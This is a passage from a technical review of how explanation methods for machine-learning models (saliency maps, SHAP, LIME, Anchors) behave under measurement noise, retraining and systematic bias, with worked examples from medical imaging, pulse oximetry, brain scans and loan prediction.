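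Tests on chest X-rays give some support to their doubts about heatmaps. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared seven heatmap methods with human experts, and all seven were significantly worse at locating signs of disease. However, this comparison tested whether the heatmaps matched expert judgment (plausibility), not whether they showed what the model relied on (faithfulness).

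Validation is also limited, because it measures how often a system is right across many patients and does not show whether it is right about a particular one. Suppose a system is 95% accurate for most patients but 75% accurate for the 10% whose oximeters read too high. Its overall accuracy would be 93%, and readers would not see the lower accuracy unless the trial reported the affected group separately. The result may also no longer apply when the hospital buys different oximeters.

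Babic and colleagues offer doctors another way to question an individual prediction, by changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes. For the patient with a lactate of 3 and a recorded saturation of 93, the linear risk score is 1.1 above average. A doctor who suspects that the oximeter reads 3 points too high can enter 90 and see the score rise to 1.7 above average. This works for any black-box model and needs no explanation method, but the doctor must already suspect the oximeter.

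Some laws require that a rejected loan applicant be given a reason. A good trial result doesn't provide one, but a readable model can provide the actual reason. Rudin notes that European Union data protection law leaves unclear whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. Babic and colleagues also prefer readable models for allocating scarce resources such as dialysis machines, even if those models are somewhat less accurate, because patients are entitled to know the rules in advance.

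### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Cinà and colleagues reply that developers need not choose between validation and explanation, since every medical system needs thorough validation anyway. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors treat in practice. Explanations could help developers discard clinically implausible models before a trial.

Critics of post hoc explanations largely accept their use in research and development. Babic and colleagues allow that researchers can use them to generate hypotheses and improve a system. Rudin describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. She concedes that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed the problem. A developer can test a suspected problem like this on thousands of images, so the explanation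 need not be right every time.

The remaining disagreement is about individual patients. Cinà and colleagues think that Ghassemi and colleagues' objection applies mainly to images, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Each feature in a health record has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it makes sense that glucose or body mass index raised the predicted risk. A doctor who sees that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless might also distrust the prediction.

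This helps when the doctor knows something that the model got wrong, but it helps less when the measurement itself is wrong. If the oximeter reads 93 instead of 90, the explanation attributes 0.6 to oxygen and 0.5 to lactate. Both figures look medically sensible, and neither would lead a doctor to check the oximeter.

On policy, the two sides are now closer than their titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues recommend a simple, readable model whenever possible and accept that explanation methods may not yet be mature enough for guidelines to require them. They would let developers use such methods but ask developers to justify their choice. Other recent work is more pessimistic. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), a review, finds that instability, limited faithfulness and too little clinical validation undermine the confidence that post hoc explanations are supposed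 to provide. The position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* argues that the field should agree on what an explanation is and what properties it must have before inventing more methods.

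## Does ordinary noise change explanations when the prediction stays the same?

Defenders and critics of post hoc explanations disagree partly about how often ordinary noise changes an explanation while the prediction stays the same. If this is rare, instability is mainly a worry about deliberate attacks, but if it is common, a second scan of the same patient may give the same diagnosis with a different explanation. The early examples with random noise covered one handwritten digit and a single pixel of one photograph. Newer experiments cover thousands of medical images and patient records, but their averages mix cases where the prediction stayed the same with cases where it changed.

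### Medical images of lower quality

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues trained four convolutional networks and four transformers on each of three public image collections: close-up photographs of skin lesions, chest X-rays of children, and cross-sectional scans of the retina. The eight networks were 91% to 95% accurate on the original test images.

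For the convolutional networks, the researchers computed plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. They also used DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity for an input with its activity for a baseline, and FinerCAM, a version of Grad-CAM that gives less weight to features shared by similar classes. For the transformers, they used AttnLRP, which passes the prediction back through the layers by fixed rules, and LibraGrad, which corrects how gradients flow through the network.

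They then degraded every test image in three ways, by lowering its contrast, compressing it as a JPEG file, or adding speckle, a grainy pattern caused by irregularities in sensors and electronics. Repetto and colleagues call all three "natural noise", but only speckle varies at random from one picture to the next. Low contrast is closer to a measurement bias.

The table shows the results for Grad-CAM on the skin images. After the original accuracy, each cell gives the network's accuracy on the degraded images and then the average structural similarity between the old and new heatmaps. A similarity of 1 means the heatmaps are identical.

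| Network | Original accuracy | Low contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 91% | 90%, 0.92 | 77%, 0.71 | 73%, 0.68 |
| DenseNet121 | 92% | 91%, 0.92 | 74%, 0.64 | 75%, 0.64 |
| VGG16 | 91% | 91%, 0.86 | 73%, 0.60 | 72%, 0.55 |
| ConvNeXt | 93% | 93%, 0.60 | 83%, 0.45 | 75%, 0.38 |

Lowering the contrast reduced the networks' accuracy by at most one percentage point. The heatmaps of three networks also stayed similar, but the similarity was only 0.60 for ConvNeXt, the most accurate network on these images. With SmoothGrad, ConvNeXt instead had the highest similarity of the four (0.82) and DenseNet121 the lowest (0.60). The ranking of Elangovan and Ting's X-ray networks also changed with the explanation method.

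### Three ways to compare two heatmaps

The ranking of the explanation methods also depends on how one measures similarity. Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the two heatmaps. The second measure is the straight-line distance between them, which adds up the squared differences over all pixels and takes the square root:

distance = √ Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Repetto and colleagues designed the third measure, which they call convolution density agreement, because two heatmaps that highlight neighbouring pixels probably point to the same thing. They average each pixel with its eight neighbours and divide each heatmap by its total, so that it becomes a distribution of importance over the image. The score is then

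agreement = 1 − JSD(A, B)

where A and B are the two distributions. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

These measures can conflict. If a heatmap's only bright pixel moves one place to the right, the distance is 1.4 and the agreement is 0.67. If a bright patch of 100 by 100 pixels fades from 1 to 0.9, the distance is 10, but the agreement is a perfect 1 because the patch is still in the same place. The distance is therefore larger for methods that highlight broad areas, as the Grad-CAM family does, than for methods that highlight scattered pixels.

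The skin image results follow this pattern. Four convolutional networks and three kinds of degradation give 12 comparisons between Grad-CAM++ and SmoothGrad.

| Measure | Grad-CAM++ more stable | SmoothGrad more stable |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 12 | 0 |
| Structural similarity | 7 | 5 |
| Distance | 1 | 11 |

The measures also conflict for the transformers. For the ViT network on compressed skin images, LibraGrad had higher agreement than AttnLRP (0.79 against 0.59) but lower structural similarity (0.42 against 0.76). A doctor who wants to know where to look would care most about agreement, while a developer who studies individual pixels might prefer another measure.

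A high agreement score also doesn't guarantee that two heatmaps are similar. Two heatmaps of independent random noise, with negative values set to zero, would score about 0.9, because averaging over neighbours makes both nearly uniform. Their structural similarity would be close to 0. Under a deliberate attack, plain gradients for ResNet50 had an agreement of 0.75 and a structural similarity of only 0.29. Repetto and colleagues think that such heatmaps often keep their overall structure. Confirming this would require comparing the 0.75 with the agreement between heatmaps of different patients.

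### Separating changed explanations from changed predictions

Compression and speckle changed many predictions as well as explanations. ResNet50's accuracy on the skin images fell from 91% to 77% after compression, so the predicted disease must have changed for at least 14% of the images, and a heatmap for a different disease should look different. Predictions can also change while accuracy stays the same, because new mistakes can offset corrected ones. Repetto and colleagues required the prediction to stay the same only in their tests of deliberate attacks.

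Their averages still allow some conclusions about the images whose prediction held. If q is the share of images whose prediction changed, then

average similarity = q × (similarity where it changed) + (1 − q) × (similarity where it held)

A prediction that is correct both times has not changed, so q, the share of predictions that changed, cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. ConvNeXt misclassified 7% of the skin images at the original contrast and 7% at the lower contrast, so q is at most 14%. The average heatmap similarity across all the images was 0.60. Even if the similarity was 0 for that entire 14%, the average for the rest would be at most 0.60/0.86, or about 0.70.

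| Images and network | Degradation | Explanation | Average similarity | Largest possible q | Similarity where the prediction held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ConvNeXt | Low contrast | Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 14% | At most 0.70 |
| Chest X-ray, VGG16 | Compression | Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 9% | At most 0.70 |
| Retina, ResNet50 | Speckle | Plain gradient | 0.32 | 16% | At most 0.38 |
| Retina, ResNet50 | Speckle | Grad-CAM | 0.90 | 16% | At least 0.88 |

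So an ordinary loss of image quality can change an explanation substantially without changing the predicted class, but it doesn't always. The two rows for the retina used the same network and the same kind of random noise, yet Grad-CAM's heatmaps hardly changed while the plain gradients changed almost completely. These limits concern only the predicted class, and the network may have become less confident in it.

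The strength of the noise matters too. Speckle reduced ResNet50's accuracy on the chest X-rays from 94% to 64%, and a hospital would probably repair or replace a machine that produced such images. The tests used a standard set of simulated defects at a chosen strength, so they don't measure how often a working scanner produces noise that strong.

Deliberate attacks changed the heatmaps more than low contrast did, even though the changes to the image were nearly invisible. The attacks changed no pixel by more than 2/255 of the brightness range and left the prediction the same. For ResNet50 on skin images, Grad-CAM's similarity fell to 0.53 under attack, compared with 0.92 under low contrast. Relying on the attack result alone would therefore lead someone to greatly overestimate the effect of a badly adjusted camera.

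For ResNet50 on skin images, SmoothGrad's structural similarity was 0.62 under low contrast, 0.61 under compression, 0.61 under speckle and 0.62 under attack. Four such different changes are unlikely to have the same effect. A more likely cause is the random noise that SmoothGrad adds, which would make even two runs on the same original image differ. If those two runs had a similarity of about 0.62, the damage to the image would have had almost no effect on the explanation. Running SmoothGrad twice on each original image would test this.

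### Small noise in patient records

In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of predictions from patient records instead of images. They used four public datasets on caesarean sections, diabetic eye disease, breast cancer and early signs of diabetes. They applied SHAP, LIME and Anchors to the same random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Anchors searches for a short if-then rule that nearly always leads to the model's prediction.

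The other two methods are models that supply their own explanations. An explainable boosting machine adds up a learned curve for each feature, plus some terms for pairs of features. TabNet is a neural network that selects which features to use for each patient.

The researchers added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every value in a patient's record. They summed the absolute changes in the attributions and averaged the sums over patients. For Anchors, they compared the features in the two rules, scoring 0 if the features were the same and 1 if the rules had none in common. The Anchors scores below are for rules required to have 90% precision.

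| Method | Caesarean section | Diabetic eye disease | Breast cancer | Early diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.0477 | 0.0428 | 0.0422 | 0.0672 |
| SHAP | 0.0002 | 0.0132 | 0.0078 | 0.0002 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.0000 | 0.0021 | 0.0175 | 0.0000 |
| TabNet | 0.0006 | 0.0009 | 0.0000 | 0.0201 |
| Anchors (separate scale) | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

SHAP's attributions for the random forest add up to a probability, so 0.0132 means they changed by a total of 1.3 percentage points on average. The forest's trees compare each feature with fixed cut-offs, and the attributions change only when noise pushes a value across one of them. Noise of 0.01 cannot push a yes-or-no answer coded as 0 or 1 across a cut-off halfway between the two. This probably explains why SHAP's attributions barely changed on the early diabetes data, which consist mostly of yes-or-no symptoms.

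LIME's explanations changed more than SHAP's on every dataset, although both methods explained the same forest. In one example from the diabetes data, LIME's explanation changed considerably while the predicted class stayed the same. But some of this change may come from LIME's random sampling. LIME's explanations were also less faithful to the forest than SHAP's. On the eye disease data, the simple model that LIME fits around each patient predicted the same class as the forest only 54% of the time.

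Anchors rules were much less stable. On the breast cancer data, each rule had about two conditions. If two such rules share one feature, the score is 0.67, so an average of 0.72 means that noise typically replaced at least one of the two features.

The way Anchors divides values into ranges may explain part of this. Its rules for the diabetes data contain conditions such as "Polydipsia > 0.00", where polydipsia means excessive thirst. If a 0 stands for "no", noise lifts it above 0.00 half the time, and the patient then meets the condition for having the symptom, even though the forest's prediction may not change. However, noise on a single patient cannot explain one published pair of rules. The first rule requires an age of at most 47.5 and the second an age above 58, but noise of 0.01 years amounts to about four days.

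TabNet's almost perfect stability on the breast cancer data is weak evidence in its favour, because its predictions there were only 43% accurate, which is worse than guessing at random between two diagnoses.

Qureshi and colleagues warn that their noise is not clinically realistic. It is the same size for every feature, whatever the units, and can turn valid records into impossible ones. In the linear risk score for lactate and oxygen, noise of 0.01 in both readings would change the SHAP contributions by a total of about 0.006 on average. The oximeter noise in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 2 points, would change them by about 0.32, more than 50 times as much. A method can therefore do very well in this benchmark and still give unreliable explanations at the bedside. The benchmark largely avoids the problem of changed predictions, since noise this small probably changes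 few of them, but many instruments have much stronger noise.

### Retrained models are not repeated measurements

Repeated measurements of the same people would provide noise of a realistic size. Two brain-imaging studies report the reliability of a model's feature weights, but both assess it by comparing models trained on different people, not by using repeated measurements.

Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, used brain scans taken while healthy adults aged 22 to 37 rested. Each feature was the correlation between activity in two of 376 brain regions, which gave 70,500 features. The researchers drew 400 unrelated people at random, split them into two groups of 200 and trained a separate linear model on each group to predict cognitive ability. They then measured how well the two models' weights matched and repeated the procedure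 100 times.

For overall cognition, the intraclass correlation between the two lists of weights, which here equals the ordinary correlation, was 0.03 with the lasso, a method that sets most weights to zero. It was 0.13 with ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights, and 0.20 with its variant, kernel ridge regression. The weights were more reliable when the models predicted a person's sex, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.48 for the same three methods. Fitting a lasso or ridge model repeatedly to the same people gave a correlation above 0.99, so the poor match came from the choice of people, not the fitting procedure.

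The usual way of checking weights hides this problem. Researchers often divide their data into 10 parts, train 10 models that each leave out a different part, and compare the weights. Any two of these models share 8/9 of their training data, so their weights will look alike even if training on a new group of people would produce very different ones. Tian and Zalesky found that such comparisons overstated the weights' reliability.

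Larger samples made feature weights more consistent only when the weights were calculated differently. *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability* (Chen, Ooi and colleagues, 2023) compared groups of about 2,630 children. With kernel ridge regression, agreement between the groups' original weights was only 0.16 for cognitive measures, 0.09 for personality and 0.08 for mental health. Agreement rose to 0.75, 0.57 and 0.53 after the Haufe transformation, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's prediction, a measure of how the two vary together.

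The example that Chen and colleagues use to explain the transformation also shows how measurement noise can change an explanation but not a prediction. Suppose that one brain connection records a child's cognitive score minus an error from head movement, and another connection records only the head movement:

connection 1 = score − movement

connection 2 = movement

A model that adds the two connections predicts the score perfectly because the movement cancels out. Suppose a child whose score is 5 points above average has two scans and moves differently in each. All averages are 0 and both weights are 1, so each connection's SHAP contribution equals its reading if we treat the features as independent.

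| Scan | Movement | Contribution of connection 1 | Contribution of connection 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Second | −1 | 6 | −1 | 5 |

The prediction is the same for both scans, but the second connection counts towards a high score in one and against it in the other. Both explanations are faithful, since the model does add these numbers, but they would mislead a neuroscientist who took the second connection for a sign of intelligence. If movement is unrelated to the score, the Haufe transformation gives that connection a weight of zero, which is the right answer for the neuroscientist but doesn't describe how the model uses the reading.

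Better agreement between groups does not make the weights correct. Chen and colleagues split the average error of an importance estimate f into two parts:

average of ‖f_true − f‖² = ‖f_true − f_mean‖² + average of ‖f − f_mean‖²

f_true is each feature's importance in the real relationship between brain and behaviour, and f_mean is the average estimate over many samples. The last term measures how much the estimates vary, so it is small when they are reliable. The term before it is the bias, which can stay large even when the estimates match each other closely.

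Neither study isolates the effect of scan noise, because the two groups contain different people as well as different measurement errors, and the two models also differ. Tian and Zalesky note that the brain measurements have poor to modest reliability, and that it remains unclear how this affects the weights.

### What repeated measurements could settle

The brain scans that Tian and Zalesky used could support a more direct test. Each participant was scanned on two consecutive days, but the researchers joined all the recordings into about one hour of data per person. A researcher could instead train a model on other people, apply it separately to each participant's two days, and compare the explanations. Brain activity itself can change from one day to the next, so the difference between the explanations would be an upper limit on the effect of measurement noise. An oximeter would separate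 noise from real change better, because blood oxygen should barely change between two readings a few seconds apart.

A second X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation, so researchers may have to use objects that imitate the body instead. With any instrument, the test should use the same trained model both times. To interpret the scores, researchers also need to explain the same image twice to see how much the explanation method varies by itself. They also need to compare the explanations of different patients with the same diagnosis to see how similar unrelated explanations usually are.

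Results should also be reported separately for cases where the prediction stayed the same. Suppose the hospital's linear risk score raises an alarm when it is more than 1.5 above average. The patient with a lactate of 3 and a true saturation of 90 has a score of 1.7 above average, and the oximeter's noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. If a nurse takes two independent readings, the main reason for the score will differ between them about 8% of the time. But it never differs when both readings raise the alarm. Lactate becomes the main reason only when oxygen contributes less than 0.5, and the score is then below 1.0, too low for an alarm. A doctor who looks at explanations only after an alarm would therefore never see the main reason change.

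## Do explanations reveal or hide systematic measurement bias?

Repeated readings cannot reveal a bias, so developers often hope that explanations will. Sometimes they do, as when they showed that the network relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays. But bias often affects the values of features that the model is supposed to use, such as blood pressure or income, and then the explanation usually looks normal. Errors in the training data can also make the model rely on a feature that has no effect on the outcome, and even a faithful explanation will then show that feature as important.

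### An offset that the model absorbs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, studied the simplest bias, a constant m added to every input both in training and in use. A unit in a network's first layer computes w · x + b. Suppose a second network has the same weights but an intercept of b − w · m, and receives x + m instead of x. Its units compute

w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b

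The offset has disappeared, and all later layers receive the same values as in the first network. The two networks therefore give identical outputs, f₂(x + m) = f₁(x), and no test of accuracy can tell them apart. Their explanations may still differ:

- Gradients agree, because differentiating both sides gives ∇f₂(x + m) = ∇f₁(x).
- Gradient times input differs by ∇f₁(x) × m, because the method multiplies the same gradient by a different input.
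- Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline. It multiplies an average gradient by the distance from the baseline to x + m, so the offset cancels if the baseline also moves by m, and remains if the baseline stays where it was.

Kindermans and colleagues tried this with white handwritten digits on a black background. One network received black as 0 and white as 1, and the other received black as −1 and white as 0. Both were 98.3% accurate. A linear model with weight w on a pixel shows what happens to the attributions:

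| Method | White stroke, first coding | White stroke, second coding | Black background, first coding | Black background, second coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | w | w | w | w |
| Gradient times input | w | 0 | 0 | −w |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | w | 0 | 0 | −w |
| Integrated Gradients from a black picture | w | w | 0 | 0 |

Gradient times input moves all the credit from the digit to the background, although the model makes the same predictions from the same pictures. The real three-layer networks showed the same pattern. SmoothGrad kept whatever flaw the underlying method had.

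A black baseline protects only against an offset that is the same for every pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every digit, the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps. A camera with some permanently over-bright pixels would have a similar effect. Using the average training picture as the baseline would avoid this problem, just as using the average patient did for the oximeter that read too high for everyone. The researchers also computed an offset to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the map for a chosen digit, but no ordinary camera fault would produce such an offset.

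They call the property of ignoring such offsets input invariance and think every explanation method should have it. One objection is that a zero baseline means a black picture in one coding and a white picture in the other, so the two maps make different comparisons and are both correct. Either way, input invariance doesn't help anyone find a biased device. The offset doesn't change the map from a method that has the property. It does change the map from a method without it, but a hospital that has only ever used the biased device has no correct map to compare it with.

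### Noisy training data shift credit to the wrong feature

A constant offset leaves the weights of a model alone. Random error in the training data does not, and its effect on the weights is systematic even though the error itself averages to zero. Suppose an outcome y equals β times a true value t, and the recorded value is x = t + e, where the error e is independent of t. Fitting a straight line gives the slope

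cov(x, y) / var(x) = β × var(t) / (var(t) + var(e))

The error increases the variance of x but does not affect the covariance, because it is unrelated to the outcome. The slope is therefore too small, an effect called attenuation. If the error varies as much as the true values, the slope is half what it should be.

*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2024) works through this bias for models that estimate the properties of stars from their light. When the true input values spread ten times as widely as their errors, the slope is only 1% too small, and when they spread three times as widely, it is 10% too small. Errors in the outcome don't bias the slope. A larger sample doesn't reduce the bias, because the number of cases does not appear in the formula. It only makes researchers more certain of the wrong slope. *Reflection on modern methods* (van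 Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) sets out to correct five myths, the first of which is that large numbers compensate for measurement error.

With several features, the credit that a noisy one loses can go to another. As *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) puts the intuition, models partly attribute the effect of a badly measured feature to related features with less error. Suppose a bank predicts how much of a loan an applicant will repay. Repayment depends on income, with effect β, and not at all on house prices in the applicant's neighbourhood. Both features have a true variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The bank records house prices accurately but income with an error variance of s². The best linear weights solve two equations:

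(1 + s²) × w_income + 0.8 × w_prices = β

0.8 × w_income + w_prices = 0.8β

The left sides contain the variances and covariance of the recorded features, and the right sides contain their covariances with repayment. The solution is

w_income = 0.36β / (0.36 + s²) and w_prices = 0.8s²β / (0.36 + s²)

The table gives the weights as fractions of β. The last column is the income weight multiplied by the spread of the recorded incomes, which makes it comparable with the weight on house prices.

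| Error variance of recorded income | Weight on income | Weight on house prices | Income weight after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 0.5625 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Income not recorded at all | – | 0.80 | – |

House prices have no effect on repayment, but they rank level with income once the standard deviation of the error reaches 0.75, three-quarters of the true spread, and they rank first when the error variance is 1. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* describes the limiting case shown in the last row, where the noisy feature is effectively missing and the related feature takes over as much of its effect as their correlation allows.

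The gradient, SHAP and the model's own weights all rank house prices first, and all three are faithful because the model does rely mainly on house prices. Stability tests would not reveal the measurement error either, since every model trained on a large new sample would have nearly the same weights. Someone checking the model for discrimination would correctly conclude that its predictions depend on where people live, but could easily miss that this happens because income is badly recorded. The error harms individual applicants. Someone whose income is two standard deviations above the mean should get a prediction 2β above the mean, but if they live in an average neighbourhood, they get only 0.53β above it on average.

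Measuring income more accurately helps, whereas adding more applicants to the data would not. If the bank averages four independent records of each person's income, the error variance falls to 0.25 and income ranks first again. Statistical corrections also exist, but van Smeden and colleagues stress that these require data on the size and structure of the error, for instance from measuring some of the same people with an accurate method.

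Even then, the corrected weights may predict worse than the uncorrected ones. In the example with an error variance of 1, the correct weights are β for income and 0 for house prices. Applied to the noisy records, they give an average squared error nearly four times that of the uncorrected weights (1.00β² against 0.26β²), because they ignore house prices, which partly make up for the poor income data. The bank therefore needs one set of weights to predict repayment from its records and another to describe what makes people repay. An explanation of the model describes only the first set.

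The direction of the distortion is hard to guess. van Smeden and colleagues call it a myth that measurement error always makes effects look smaller. In the loan example, the error made the effect of house prices look larger than its true value of zero. Error in a third variable that the analysis adjusts for can make an estimate too high or too low, and so can error that depends on the outcome, as when sick people remember their family's illnesses better than healthy people do.

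### Four kinds of error in five kinds of model

Not every error weakens the slope. In Berkson error, the true value scatters around the recorded one instead of the other way round. An example is a study that assigns everyone in a district the pollution level at the nearest monitoring station. Now t = x + e, with e independent of x, so

cov(x, y) / var(x) = β × cov(x, x + e) / var(x) = β

The slope is correct, although predictions are less accurate because the record misses the differences within a district. *Berkson Error* (2026) notes that features predicted by another model have this kind of error, so their slopes need no correction. But the slope can be wrong if the model contains another feature, such as distance from a main road, that carries information about the part of a person's exposure that the record misses. The model will then attribute some of the effect of exposure to that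 feature.

These derivations apply to linear models. A 2026 simulation, *Effect of Features Burdened with Classical Error, Misclassifications, Berkson Error*, covers more complicated ones. It compares ordinary random error, wrong categories, Berkson error and the replacement of individual values with group averages. The researchers tested each kind of error at several strengths on generalized linear models, support vector machines, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, with both numerical and categorical outcomes. They retuned every model for each dataset so that a poor fit to the corrupted data would not look like an effect of the error. Measurement error generally made predictions worse, and it could significantly change the ranking and apparent contribution of the most predictive features. These effects varied with the kind of error and the kind of model. The researchers also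 warn that people can mistake a loss of accuracy caused by measurement error for a change in the population.

The simulation used permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions get. In the loan example with an error variance of 1, shuffling income raises the average squared error by 0.28β² and shuffling house prices raises it by 0.69β², so this measure also ranks the irrelevant feature first. However, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that shuffling can be highly misleading when features are related, because it creates unrealistic cases, such as people with very low incomes in the most expensive streets. When features are correlated, a changed ranking may therefore partly reflect the shuffling.

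Importance scores from clean data also do little to predict which errors will matter. *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile* (2026) reports that corrupting minor features in the training data can disrupt a model more than their scores suggest. Accuracy does not reliably reveal these errors either. When corruption had a significant effect, it usually improved measured performance, in 86% of such cases on a German credit dataset and 91% on another. The researchers suspect that outliers accidentally made the rarer class easier to separate, but they did not test this.

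### Features that cancel shared noise

In the head-movement example from brain imaging, the explanation credited a connection that recorded only movement because the model used it to correct for movement in another connection. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the outcome but related to an error in a feature that does matter, so the best model subtracts it.

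In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) calculated how common explanation methods treat a suppressor variable. Their simplest case has the same structure as the head-movement example, with a suppressor that alone predicts no better than chance.

In their general case, x₁ is a signal of +1 or −1 plus a disturbance, and x₂, the suppressor, is a second disturbance that is only partly correlated with the first. If the disturbances have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear model is proportional to

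x₁ − (c × s₁ / s₂) × x₂

In one of their examples, c is 0.8 and the variances of the disturbances are 0.8 and 0.5. The suppressor, x₂, has a weight of −1.01, slightly larger in magnitude than the weight of x₁, the only informative feature. Because x₂ varies less than x₁, its average SHAP value is only about half as large, but that is still high for a feature that carries no information about the outcome. Subtracting the suppressor does improve the model's predictions, raising accuracy from about 87% with x₁ alone to about 97%.

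Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations and permutation importance all assign importance to the suppressor. So do both forms of SHAP, including the one that accounts for correlations between features. Pixel flipping, a version of the erasure test of faithfulness, also counts the suppressor as important, so it would give a higher score to an explanation that highlights it.

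Some methods give it exactly zero. One is the Haufe transformation, because the suppressor's covariance with the model's output is

c × s₁ × s₂ − (c × s₁ / s₂) × s₂² = 0

Another method averages the model's predictions over cases with the same value of x₂ and checks whether the average changes with x₂. The average doesn't change, because x₁ tends to rise and fall with x₂ and their effects on the prediction cancel. Wilming and colleagues say these methods succeed because they use the correlations in the training data as well as the model.

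Suppressors also occur outside brain scans. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model may have to subtract the normal level for the patient's age. Suppose that level is 90 plus half the patient's age, and that the average patient is 60 years old with a pressure of 120. An 80-year-old with a pressure of 140 is 10 points above the normal level of 130. SHAP attributes 140 − 120 = 20 points to blood pressure and −0.5 × (80 − 60) = −10 points to age. A doctor could take this to mean that old age protects against the disease, and reject a correct model.

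Haufe and colleagues conclude that feature attributions cannot reliably support intended uses such as checking a model against medical knowledge, finding new causes of disease or choosing a treatment. They want methods to credit a feature only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, and they note that interpretable models can also give weight to suppressors.

This requirement is too strict for some purposes. Suppose a lamp has a switch at each end of a staircase and is on when exactly one switch is up. If people leave each switch up or down at random, neither switch alone is associated with the light, so neither could receive credit, although together they determine it. Crediting a suppressor is also useful when inputs may be faulty. If a clerk enters the 80-year-old's age as 60, the model puts the patient 20 points above normal instead of 10. Age is not associated with the disease,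 but the attribution correctly shows that the prediction depends on it, so a wrong age leads to a wrong prediction.

### Proxies and errors that affect one group

The most consequential bias may be in the outcome a model learns to predict. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted health care costs as a stand-in for health needs. Because Black patients had less access to care, the system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

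An explanation of a model that predicts health spending can be faithful to the model without revealing that spending understates the illness of patients with poorer access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but last year the health system spent $10,000 on one and, because of poorer access, $7,000 on the other. A simple model predicts that spending on each patient will be the same in the coming year. Relative to average spending of $5,000 per patient, past spending adds $5,000 to the first prediction and $2,000 to the second. These attributions correctly account for the predicted spending, but nothing in the calculation measures how ill the patients are. A reader who sees that past spending dominates might question whether spending is the right thing to predict, but identifying which patients are disadvantaged requires a separate measure of illness, such as the signs of uncontrolled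 disease that Obermeyer and colleagues used.

With pulse oximeters, the error is in an input. Martin and colleagues found that when true saturation was 92% or lower, between 7.6% and 62.2% of readings for patients with darker skin were still above 94%, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% for patients with lighter skin, depending on the device. False alarms were less common for patients with darker skin, as one would expect from devices that read too high for them. All the patients were on ventilators in intensive care, so the rates may differ for people who use the same devices at home.

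A model that receives skin tone as a feature can correct this error, and its explanation then looks like evidence of discrimination. Suppose an oximeter reads 1 point too high for the tenth of patients with the darkest skin, and a model estimates true saturation by subtracting 1 point for them. The average true saturation is 96 in both groups, so the average reading is 96.1. For two patients with a true saturation of 90, the SHAP contributions are:

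| Patient | Reading | Contribution of reading | Contribution of skin tone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 91 | −5.1 | −0.9 | 90 |
| Lighter skin | 90 | −6.1 | +0.1 | 90 |

The model treats both patients correctly, but an auditor would see that dark skin changes the estimate by nearly a point. Skin tone is a suppressor here because it is related only to the device's error, not to true saturation. Haufe and colleagues warn that high importance for a protected attribute may only mean that the model is removing unwanted variation from other features. If the hospital deleted skin tone to make the model look fair and adjusted only the intercept, the darker-skinned patient's estimated saturation would be 0.9 points too high.

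Subtracting a constant would not fully correct a real oximeter, however. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found in experiments on pigs that pigment makes the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen, so the device's output responds too weakly. This fits the clinical finding that the overestimate grows as oxygen falls. Suppose a device is accurate at 96 but registers only three-quarters of any drop below that. True saturations of 90 and 84 then appear as 91.5 and 87, and their contributions to an estimate that treats the readings as correct are −4.5 and −9 instead of −6 and −12, so the error is largest for the sickest patients. A constant offset would not affect gradients, but this error makes them misleading too, because the model's estimate falls by 1 point for each point that the displayed saturation falls but by only 0.75 for each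 point that the true saturation falls.

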